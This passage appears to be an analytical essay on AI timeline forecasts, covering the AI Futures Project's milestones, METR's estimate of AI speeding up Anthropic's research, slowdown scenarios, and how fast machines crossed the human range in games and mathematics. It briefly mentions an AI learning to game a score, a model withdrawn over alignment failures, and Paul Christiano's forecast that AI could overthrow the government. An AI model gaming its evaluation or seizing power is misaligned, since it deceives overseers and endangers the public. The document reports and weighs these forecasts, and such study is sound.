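Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the previous one. If each doubling also makes AI useful enough to double the company's effective research effort, the next one takes 25% less time, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling raises effective effort only 1.2 times, the next one takes 25% longer. AI still helps in the second case, but progress slows unless the company keeps adding staff and chips. A company in either situation could measure a doubled pace this year.

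Limited computing power makes weak feedback more likely. In the square-root formula above, doubling labor with the same supply of chips raises the pace by only 41%, because more AI researchers would compete for the same chips to run their experiments. Choosing better experiments could compensate, but the automated systems described so far leave most of those choices to people.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, for both training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would significantly prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and the public can't see the analysis. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's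 research.

On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks much of the reaction in November came from people who should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same thing. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the forecast date a lot.

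The estimate of 1.9 also applies to only one company, and the estimate across all developers is 1.4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not given outsiders a comparable look at their unreleased models and internal data. This matters less for dating the stages, because the first company to reach a stage sets the date, but a forecast based on the doubling depends on a single company continuing at its present pace. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against the threshold in its safety policy.

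## Milestones on the way to AI that beats top experts

If AI is speeding up AI research, the order in which it acquires skills matters, because some skills help a company build its next system and others don't. The AI Futures Project chose its milestones with this in mind. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project defined them roughly as follows:

- An automated coder does all the coding work of a company that is building AGI, so it could replace the entire coding staff.
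- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does all the company's AI research and makes its human researchers obsolete. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, matches that of the top human researcher.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- TED-AI matches or outperforms top human experts on nearly every cognitive task.
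- Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the distance between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definitions that use distances are easiest to picture in chess, because players have ratings. If the median professional had a rating of 2400 and the world's best player 2850, a superintelligent chess program would need 3750. Researchers have no such ratings, so people may disagree about whether an AI has reached these milestones.

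They may also disagree about the automated coder, which depends on whether a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update objected that no company faces this choice. The reader added that losing every engineer could be a catastrophe, a big setback or no loss, and that a company might take a long time to move from one to the next. Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged the weakness but said that the alternatives his team had considered all seemed worse. Another reader complained that TED-AI means little until somebody defines "virtually all", since the last few percent of tasks may be much harder than the rest.

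### Each milestone helps to produce the next

Google DeepMind's levels rank AI by the share of skilled people it outperforms, and reaching one level doesn't necessarily help bring about the next. The AI Futures Project's milestones form a causal chain, because an automated coder lets a company test ideas faster, which helps it build a superhuman AI researcher, which can then work on making AI better at everything else. The scenario *AI 2027* follows the same sequence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it as coding agents substantially speeding up AI research in 2027, AI passing the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arriving by early 2028.

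AI could reach SAR by outperforming the best AI researchers while it is still worse than most people at planning a wedding or training a new colleague. The stage at which AI outperforms almost all humans could therefore come before or after SAR, so a forecast for SAR doesn't date it. A forecast for TED-AI gives a latest date for that stage, because an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks already outperforms almost all humans at them.

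The step from SAR to TED-AI is the least certain. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough". A superhuman AI researcher might find much better training methods and still lack the data to train on. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quotes Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will exist only once companies have deployed AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, years could pass between SAR and TED-AI, however good the AI researcher is.

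### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for this chain of milestones with a computer simulation, the AI Futures Model. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a company doubles its computing power and halves the amount it needs for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

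The simulation starts with coding. Its original version extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can do tasks as long as the forecaster thinks an automated coder would need to handle. The trend slows if the supply of chips, money or researchers grows more slowly, and speeds up if AI accelerates research or if doublings of the time horizon get easier.

Once AI can do all the coding, computing power for experiments becomes the main constraint. In the model with median settings, coding is then about 32 times as productive as it would be without AI. Research speeds up by less than that, because the company can't test most of the extra code without more chips. Progress then depends more on research taste. The forecasters guess that the best researchers get about four times as much out of an experiment as median researchers do. If a company can run 100 large experiments a month and a median researcher's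 choices would produce 10 useful results, the best researcher's would produce about 40.

After SAR, progress feeds on itself through research taste, as better AI picks better experiments, which lead to better AI. But good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed supply of chips. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. If taste improves too slowly, progress fizzles out until the company gets more computing power. The simulations include both outcomes, and in the fastest ones superintelligence arrives within months of SAR. In December, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance that it would come within three.

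### Measured inputs and guesses

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR measures time horizons, and outsiders can estimate the growth of computing power reasonably well, but nobody has measured how good AI must be to replace a whole coding staff.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder needed an 80% time horizon of one year, and Lifland thought it needed 125 years. They disagreed partly because Lifland wanted a higher success rate. They also counted teamwork differently. A program that takes 100 engineers a year to write could count as a one-year task or a 100-year task. Kokotajlo also argued that an automated coder only has to handle tasks long enough for its abilities to start growing faster than the demands on it. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument.

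Going from a horizon of one year to one of 125 years takes seven doublings. At Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months, seven doublings would take 31 months. In the model they take only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because the later doublings come faster.

The forecast depends even more on how much faster successive doublings come, which is also a guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the setting for whether doublings get easier could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this setting, and that direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers would narrow the range. METR's own model, which doesn't separate coding from research taste, predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

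The AI Futures Project made a similar change in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

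The result depends heavily on the current uplift, and the evidence for that is poor:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the number comes from | Automated coder, if the rest of Kokotajlo's guesses are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR trial, which METR thinks is too low | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

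They also fit a curve to the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but this method still requires guessing how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

After coding, the most important guess is how quickly AI's research taste improves. The model measures this in standard deviations of human ability. Kokotajlo estimates a gain of 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, so an AI with the taste of a median researcher would surpass about 99.9% of researchers after one such year. At Lifland's April rate of 2.1, it would need about 17 months at the same pace. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, Lifland's rate lengthens the gap between the automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

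In the summer, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his rate to 2.3.

### How the forecasts have moved

The table gives medians, except in the November column. The 2030 entry is for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone that the project used before it introduced the automated coder.

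| Milestone | Forecaster | April 2025 | December 2025 – January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Slightly earlier | – |
| Automated coder | Lifland | 2030 | Mid-2032 | About early 2031 | Slightly earlier | – |
| SAR | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | End of 2028 | Likely in 2027 |
| SAR | Lifland | – | – | – | About 2030 | Likely in 2027 |
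| TED-AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | – | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| TED-AI | Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | – | – | 35–65% before 2028 |

(The November range for TED-AI covers the whole team. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in August, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.)

In December 2025 the forecasts moved later, mainly because the project had rebuilt its model and less because of new evidence about AI. The old model's medians for full coding automation were 2027 to 2028, and the new model's were three to five years later. The project had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave late 2030, and he added about a year and a half for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's intuition was that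 the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

According to the AI Futures Project, both men had returned towards earlier dates by April 2026, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland by a similar amount. METR had by then published shorter doubling times, and both forecasters put the current doubling time close to the recent trend, at 4 and 4.5 months. Lifland gave slightly more weight to growth slowing towards its older rate.

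The August update changed the method far more than the dates. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for the automated coder whether he used horizons, uplift or revenue. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The forecasters had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, but the team acknowledged that it might still have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

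After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months. If METR is right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 before it had automated all coding, which contradicts the main reason for the December 2025 shift to later dates. The dates have moved by years in both directions within 20 months, so the November dates could easily move again.

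### How *AI 2027* is holding up

The AI Futures Project also updates its forecasts by comparing events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. The forecasters estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and shift the remaining dates accordingly. Their first estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

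The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. On the project's own figures, uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. An *AI 2027* author replied that company revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and revenue at least shows that customers find AI useful. The August update now estimates that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than the scenario had assumed. The low uplift score therefore partly reflects a lower starting point, rather than slower progress.

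Other parts of the story are harder to quantify. The chapter on coding automation in early 2026 was close to what happened, but the next one, in which China consolidates its AI projects under the government, mostly didn't come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that any individual detail of such a scenario is unlikely, and guessed 10% or 20% for one of its claims about the goals AI would develop. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the forecast dates.

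In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. That lead concerns only this contribution, so it doesn't contradict the 70–90% figure, which averages many measures. But uplift, which is closely related to this contribution, was well behind most of the other measures in August. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a few months, or one of the estimates is wrong.

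### The November methods

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast SAR, and nearly all of them point to 2027:

| Method | What it assumes | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does keep following their trend | Late 2027 |
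| Uplift per capability point | Each point on Epoch AI's index adds a growing factor of uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI research can accelerate through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecast based on research taste is July or September, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty about the inputs. The forecast based on uplift per capability point is December if staff reports are accurate, and July if all meaningful automation happened in the past 12 months. Several of the simple extrapolations leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the labor-uplift date too early.

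For the filtered forecast, Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model many times with different settings and kept only the runs that agreed with METR. In the median run they kept, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR came later than February 2027, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs they had kept.

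The filter keeps a very unusual set of runs. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures had reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November. If the model's structure is wrong, and not just its settings, the remaining runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons and forecast poorly after that. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why the model failed but reached no strong conclusion.

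The filtered forecast also assumes that the 1.7 figure is correct. Suppose that METR would be ten times as likely to report its result if the true speed-up were 1.7 times or more than if it were lower. A forecaster who had believed the 4% should then raise it to only about 29%. To justify 70%, METR's result would have to be 56 times as likely. This argument depends on the 4%, however, which came from a model full of guesses. Others had underestimated the speed-up too. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

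The methods are much less independent than they look in a list. The taste extrapolation uses the same recent speed-up that METR measured, and the filtered model uses METR's estimate directly. The labor-uplift and automation figures come from Anthropic's staff and from Claude's ratings of Anthropic's work. Davidson's model yields a date only if a software-only acceleration is possible, which is a major point of disagreement. If Anthropic's internal data overstate its recent progress, most of the dates would move later.

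The methods that extrapolate reported uplift and automation levels depend least on METR's estimate. They give mid-2028 and late 2027 for SAR, which seems a more reasonable range than the filtered model's February 2027. Both still rely on one company's reports about itself.

### How fast AI learns judgement

ronbodkin's model shows how much one guess can change the November dates. It splits research taste in two. One part is knowing which results from small experiments will also hold in large ones. AI can practise this, because the large experiment eventually shows whether it was right. The other part is knowing whether a better score makes the AI more useful in practice. Researchers can be fooled about that for a long time, especially if an AI has learned to game the score.

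In the main version, AI improves at the checkable part by 3 standard deviations a year, the rate the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste in general. It improves at the other part by only 0.5 a year, though nobody has measured this rate. This gives a date of February 2029 for TED-AI. If AI improves at both parts by 3 standard deviations a year, the date is June 2027, 20 months earlier.

The 0.5 is a guess, but AI does seem to be improving more slowly at work without checkable answers. Redwood Research also thinks AI's judgement lags behind its ability to carry out tasks. P-Zero's tests can't show whether improvement is slower on such work, because they used tasks with checkable answers.

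### Other forecasts from the same months

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project has gone somewhat too far. He gives SAR a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028, so he and the project disagree mostly about one year.

Paul Christiano's forecast is more alarming, but it is about how powerful AI will be, and he doesn't give dates for SAR or TED-AI. In his November lectures and his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI was on pace for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months. He gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year. Building it would probably require a superhuman AI researcher, so his chance of SAR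 by late 2027 is presumably at least one in three. That is also close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028.

Christiano's view carries some extra weight because he was once known for arguing the opposite. The AI Futures Project cites his essay *Takeoff speeds* as a case for a slow takeoff. Still, he and the AI Futures Project aren't fully independent of each other. Mother Jones describes the people who make these forecasts as a small world and notes that Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. The magazine calls the idea that AI could overthrow the government by May an outlier.

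A few months earlier, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave much later dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He put the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This is an easier target than TED-AI, which has to match top experts. He thinks improving AI may get harder at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, and that a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress. He wrote this before METR's report, but the report addresses only some of his reasons.

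Ramez Naam objects that the forecasts imply that by next year AI will do tasks on its own that take people years. Naam says data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing far shorter tasks, and that the gap between the forecasts and the data widens every month. This is a strong objection to the April version of the model, which required an 80% horizon of at least a year. It is weaker against the November methods, most of which don't use time horizons. But a company is unlikely to lay off its engineers soon if its AI fails a fifth of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, so Naam's figures make an automated coder at OpenAI in early 2027 hard to believe.

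When METR published its result for Mythos in May, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of reliability and that METR's graph covers only software. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already addressed the first point by requiring 80% success. They have no such answer to the second, because their model relies on guesswork to convert skill at AI research into skill at everything else. The second point therefore counts more against their TED-AI dates than their SAR dates.

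### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some forecasters weren't allowing for one. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, and the November dates also assume no deliberate slowdown.

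The assumption was already questionable, since OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI also had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. But these steps seem to have delayed OpenAI only slightly, since Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Astra 6.2 was out by Thanksgiving. Meanwhile, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. A pause at one company delays SAR only if that company would have reached it first, or if the others stop too.

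A short pause by all the leading companies could still push SAR from 2027 into 2028. If they stopped for four months and made no research progress in that time, a date of September 2027 would become January 2028. They would probably lose less than four months, because researchers could keep looking for better methods while the large training runs were on hold.

Forecasters also have to consider that companies and governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing alarmingly fast, which is when SAR would otherwise come in 2027. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on course for SAR in 2027. A slowdown is 50% likely if it is and 10% likely if it isn't, and any slowdown pushes SAR past the end of the year. The chance of SAR in 2027 is then 50% times 50%, or 25%. Using the overall chance of a slowdown, which is 30%, would wrongly give 50% times 70%, or 35%.

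How long a slowdown would last depends on what it restricts. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run, partly to estimate the effect of limits on computing power. In late November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text during pretraining, the first and broadest part of training, and proposed using this as a measure for pacing. A limit based on this measure might leave companies free to improve research taste in later training. ronbodkin considers requiring people to understand and answer for the research AI does, which would slow progress by taking up researchers' time, even if the company had all the chips it wanted.

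The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario with a much longer slowdown, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The story runs to 2040, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list rather than another prediction, so that date isn't comparable to the project's forecasts of 2027.

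## From beating almost all humans to beating the best

To go from outperforming almost all humans to outperforming all humans at everything, AI has to overtake the people who are still ahead of it, and do so at every task, including physical work. These two changes are easier to date separately, so we will first keep the tasks the same and expand only the comparison group, from almost everyone to everyone.

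### The last one percent

The last 1% of people sounds like a small remainder, but more than half of the distance may lie there. Suppose that an ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. We can then measure how far anyone is above the median person in standard deviations. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the middle.)

| Standard | Standard deviations above the median |
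|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 2.3 |
| Best of 50,000 people | 4.1 |
| Best of 8 billion people | 6.3 |

The 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best person alive is another 4 above that. An AI that gained one standard deviation a year would need a little over two years to go from the median to the 99th percentile, and four more to overtake the best person.

The distance from the 99th percentile to the best person is shorter if few people have the skill. Among the 50,000 radiologists assumed earlier, it is only 1.8 standard deviations. Kokotajlo assumes that AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace. At that rate, AI would improve by 1.8 standard deviations in about seven months and by 4 in about 16.

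These figures may be badly misleading, because a standard deviation measures how rare an ability is among people, which may have little to do with how hard it is to build a machine that has it. The tallest person alive is many standard deviations above the median, but a crane rising a metre a minute would pass the median height and then the tallest person's height less than a minute later. We can convert standard deviations of height into metres, but nobody knows of a similar unit for intelligence that we could use to work out how much AI progress a standard deviation takes.

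The bell curve is an assumption. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were the most numerous. In one round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. If ability is this lopsided, the best people could be further ahead than the table suggests.

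### Whether the human range is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises his argument. In numbers of neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution it took, he argues, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial, though people tend to picture the two as about equal.

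Nick Bostrom draws the scale in a similar way. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that the scale's accuracy matters because the width of the human range determines how much time people have between AI useful enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten humanity's survival.

The argument that AI will cross the narrow human range quickly also depends on how similar human brains are. They are nearly identical to one another when compared with the brains of other animals, so turning an ordinary mind into a brilliant one should take little redesign. AI developers who have reached the level of the "village idiot", Yudkowsky's term for the bottom of the scale, would then be most of the way to Einstein.

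AI Impacts objects to this step. Every generation of people acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if it were very hard to design a better brain. A car with a blocked fuel line has nearly the same design as one that runs well, but that doesn't make it easy to turn a slow car design into a fast one. This is a good objection to inferring fast progress from the similarity of human brains, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow.

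The width of the range also depends on the unit. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared on Overcoming Bias, a reader suggested the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale on which all humans score about 13 and superintelligence could reach 50. Another replied that this quotient doesn't measure intelligence. AI's uneven abilities also make it hard to place on any such scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that ranking intelligence along a single line puts narrow AI below people even when it is better than them at its one task.

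### How long machines took to cross it

To test whether machines cross the range of human ability quickly, AI Impacts has collected dates for skills in which they have already crossed much or all of it.

| Skill | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best player, 1994 | About 38 years |
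| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level | Above the world champion, 2011 | 2–3 years |

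Chess has the best data because its players have ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. Computers went from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year on average. At that pace, it takes 16 years to get from average to professional and another 16 to pass the human record. (Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning a match doesn't prove that a computer has the higher rating.)

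Most adults play chess badly or not at all, so a program at beginner level may already have been better than the typical adult. A program that could beat an average club player was probably better than almost all adults. It took decades more for programs to beat everybody.

In StarCraft, a few people stayed ahead of AI after it had overtaken almost everyone else. Kahn (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*, reports that DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, which made it better than about 85% of players. AlphaStar then played against versions of itself and became better than 99.8% of players. Over 44 days of training, it played the equivalent of 200 years of games. Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, still thought that 50 to 100 people could beat it. The 2018 date in the table, from Korzekwa (2020), is when an earlier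 version beat a professional ranked about 13th, so it doesn't mark when AI overtook everyone.

The date when AI beats everyone at a task depends on the best individual, so one exceptional person can delay it by years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) recounts that the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley in 1994 and became champion only because Tinsley withdrew with cancer. Tinsley was far ahead of every other player, so without him Chinook would have been the best in the world sooner.

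The point at which AI surpassed the best human players is clearer in Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and that a newer version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games that October.

The short crossings are harder to interpret. For classifying photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its untrained level from five people (the testers and a few friends) and its trained level from the better of two people who had practised. Nobody knows how well a real champion would do. In *Jeopardy!*, the computer took two or three years to cross just the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

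Slate Star Codex finds this evidence very convincing. The evidence counts against the idea that AI will move quickly through the human range simply because human brains are alike. But AI Impacts acknowledges that most of the well-documented cases are board games, and for much of that time small teams were working on slow computers. The number of years therefore depends on how much effort people put in as well as on how wide the range is.

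Progress was much faster in mathematics, where companies have recently spent heavily. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants after about 34 years and to prove publishable theorems after about 43, a gap of roughly ten years. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025 and had settled more than a dozen open research questions by August 2026. The survey's milestone was harder, because AI had to prove theorems routinely and alone, and choose them itself. Even so, AI went from school contests to research problems in about a year. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers still expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems.

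Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, though he adds that this period is a small part of AI's 75-year history. One possible reason for the delay is that language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty by ordinary people but very little by geniuses. Models could therefore reach the ordinary level quickly by imitation, but then need other methods to go further.

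Mathematics seems a better guide than chess for forecasting the next few years, because AI's progress in it comes from current methods and budgets. That progress suggests that AI could take one to three years to go from beating almost all humans to beating the best in fields where a computer can check the answers. It could take much longer in work such as management or teaching, for which there is no comparable case yet.

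### What researchers expect after human level

Researchers disagree about how soon AI that far exceeds people will follow AI that matches them. The most recent evidence is the Cybernews poll of October 2026, which defined superintelligence as AI considerably better than the best experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech reports that 5.9% of respondents said it already existed, compared with 22.3% for AGI, so at least 16% think AGI is here but superintelligence isn't. Another 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% think superintelligence needs a breakthrough, while just over half think AGI does. Some respondents evidently expect that methods good enough to match people won't be enough to far surpass the best.

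*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about the interval directly. Respondents assumed that HLMI exists and gave the chance of AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 2 years and within 30 years. The survey adapted its definition of HLMI from a 2012–13 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which used a much lower bar. There, HLMI meant a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human, and respondents were asked how soon afterward a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

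| Survey | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all respondents | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |

Müller and Bostrom's question fits the step from almost everybody to everybody better than AI Impacts' does, because it starts from a typical person. A straight line between their two overall medians puts the chance of completing that step at 50% after about 19 years. But 115 of the 170 respondents had attended conferences that Müller or both men organised. Those at the conference on artificial general intelligence were the most confident, with a median of 90% within 30 years. The 29 most-cited authors who replied reached 50% only after 30 years.

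Since AI Impacts' HLMI already beats human workers at every task, thezvi argues that AI will be vastly better than people "zero (0) years after HLMI". Strictly, that doesn't follow, because a machine could be only slightly better at every task. But AI Impacts' respondents start from a much higher level of AI than Müller and Bostrom's do, and still give the same 10% chance that AI will become vastly better than people within two years. This is another sign that they paid little attention to the exact definitions.

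Researchers' answers about what would happen after HLMI also barely changed between 2016 and 2023, even though their expected date for HLMI came 14 years closer. In 2023, they gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI. That is twice the chance they gave to vastly better AI, so some may think AI could transform research without being far more capable than people.

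Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to go gradually from assistant to autonomous AI developer, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. Their answers do not reflect METR's November findings on Anthropic.

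### Three meanings of "all humans"

A forecast that AI will outperform "all humans" could mean any of three things:

- **Each person in their best field.** AI is a better chess player than the best chess player, a better surgeon than the best surgeon, and so on.
- **The best team or institution.** AI designs a better jet engine than the best engine company, where thousands of engineers divide up work that no individual could do.
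- **Humanity combined.** AI can achieve more than everyone in the world working together.

The all-humans stage uses the first meaning, because it compares AI with each person at each task. The AI Musk describes, which is smarter than all humans together, would have to meet the third. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence is closer to the second and third.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* explains that researchers testing diagnostic skill usually combine several experts' opinions to decide the right diagnosis, then grade individual experts against it. A program can outperform every individual expert on such a test, but it can't outperform the panel, because it would lose a mark for noticing a sign of disease that the whole panel had missed.

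Whether people may use AI matters even more when AI is compared with all of humanity combined. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. If that is right, humanity's abilities include those of its AI, so AI can't overtake humans and AI together.

### Many copies without a genius

AI could outperform humanity combined even if no single copy were a genius. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the low end, a million copies running at ten times human speed for 168 hours a week, instead of 40, would do as many hours of work as 42 million full-time people. If the world has about 10 million researchers, the copies would do about four times as much research labor as all of them combined, even if each copy is only as good as a median researcher.

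Running many copies of an AI can also make up for limited ability on hard problems. If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one solution. But somebody has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is easy for a formal proof and hard for a business plan. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent. More copies won't help if none of them can think of the necessary idea.

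Coordination also limits the gain. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 1,000 has almost 500,000. Copies can read each other's notes much faster than people can, but they still have to divide the work sensibly and combine the results. Having one worker think ten times as fast avoids part of this problem, because that worker doesn't have to coordinate with anyone.

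Some experiments have to run for years, however fast or numerous the AIs are. Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking and laboratory planning and six years of trials in patients. If AI cut the first four years to almost nothing, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. Mathematics has no such delay, which is one reason AI could surpass all the world's mathematicians together long before it had a comparable lead in medicine.

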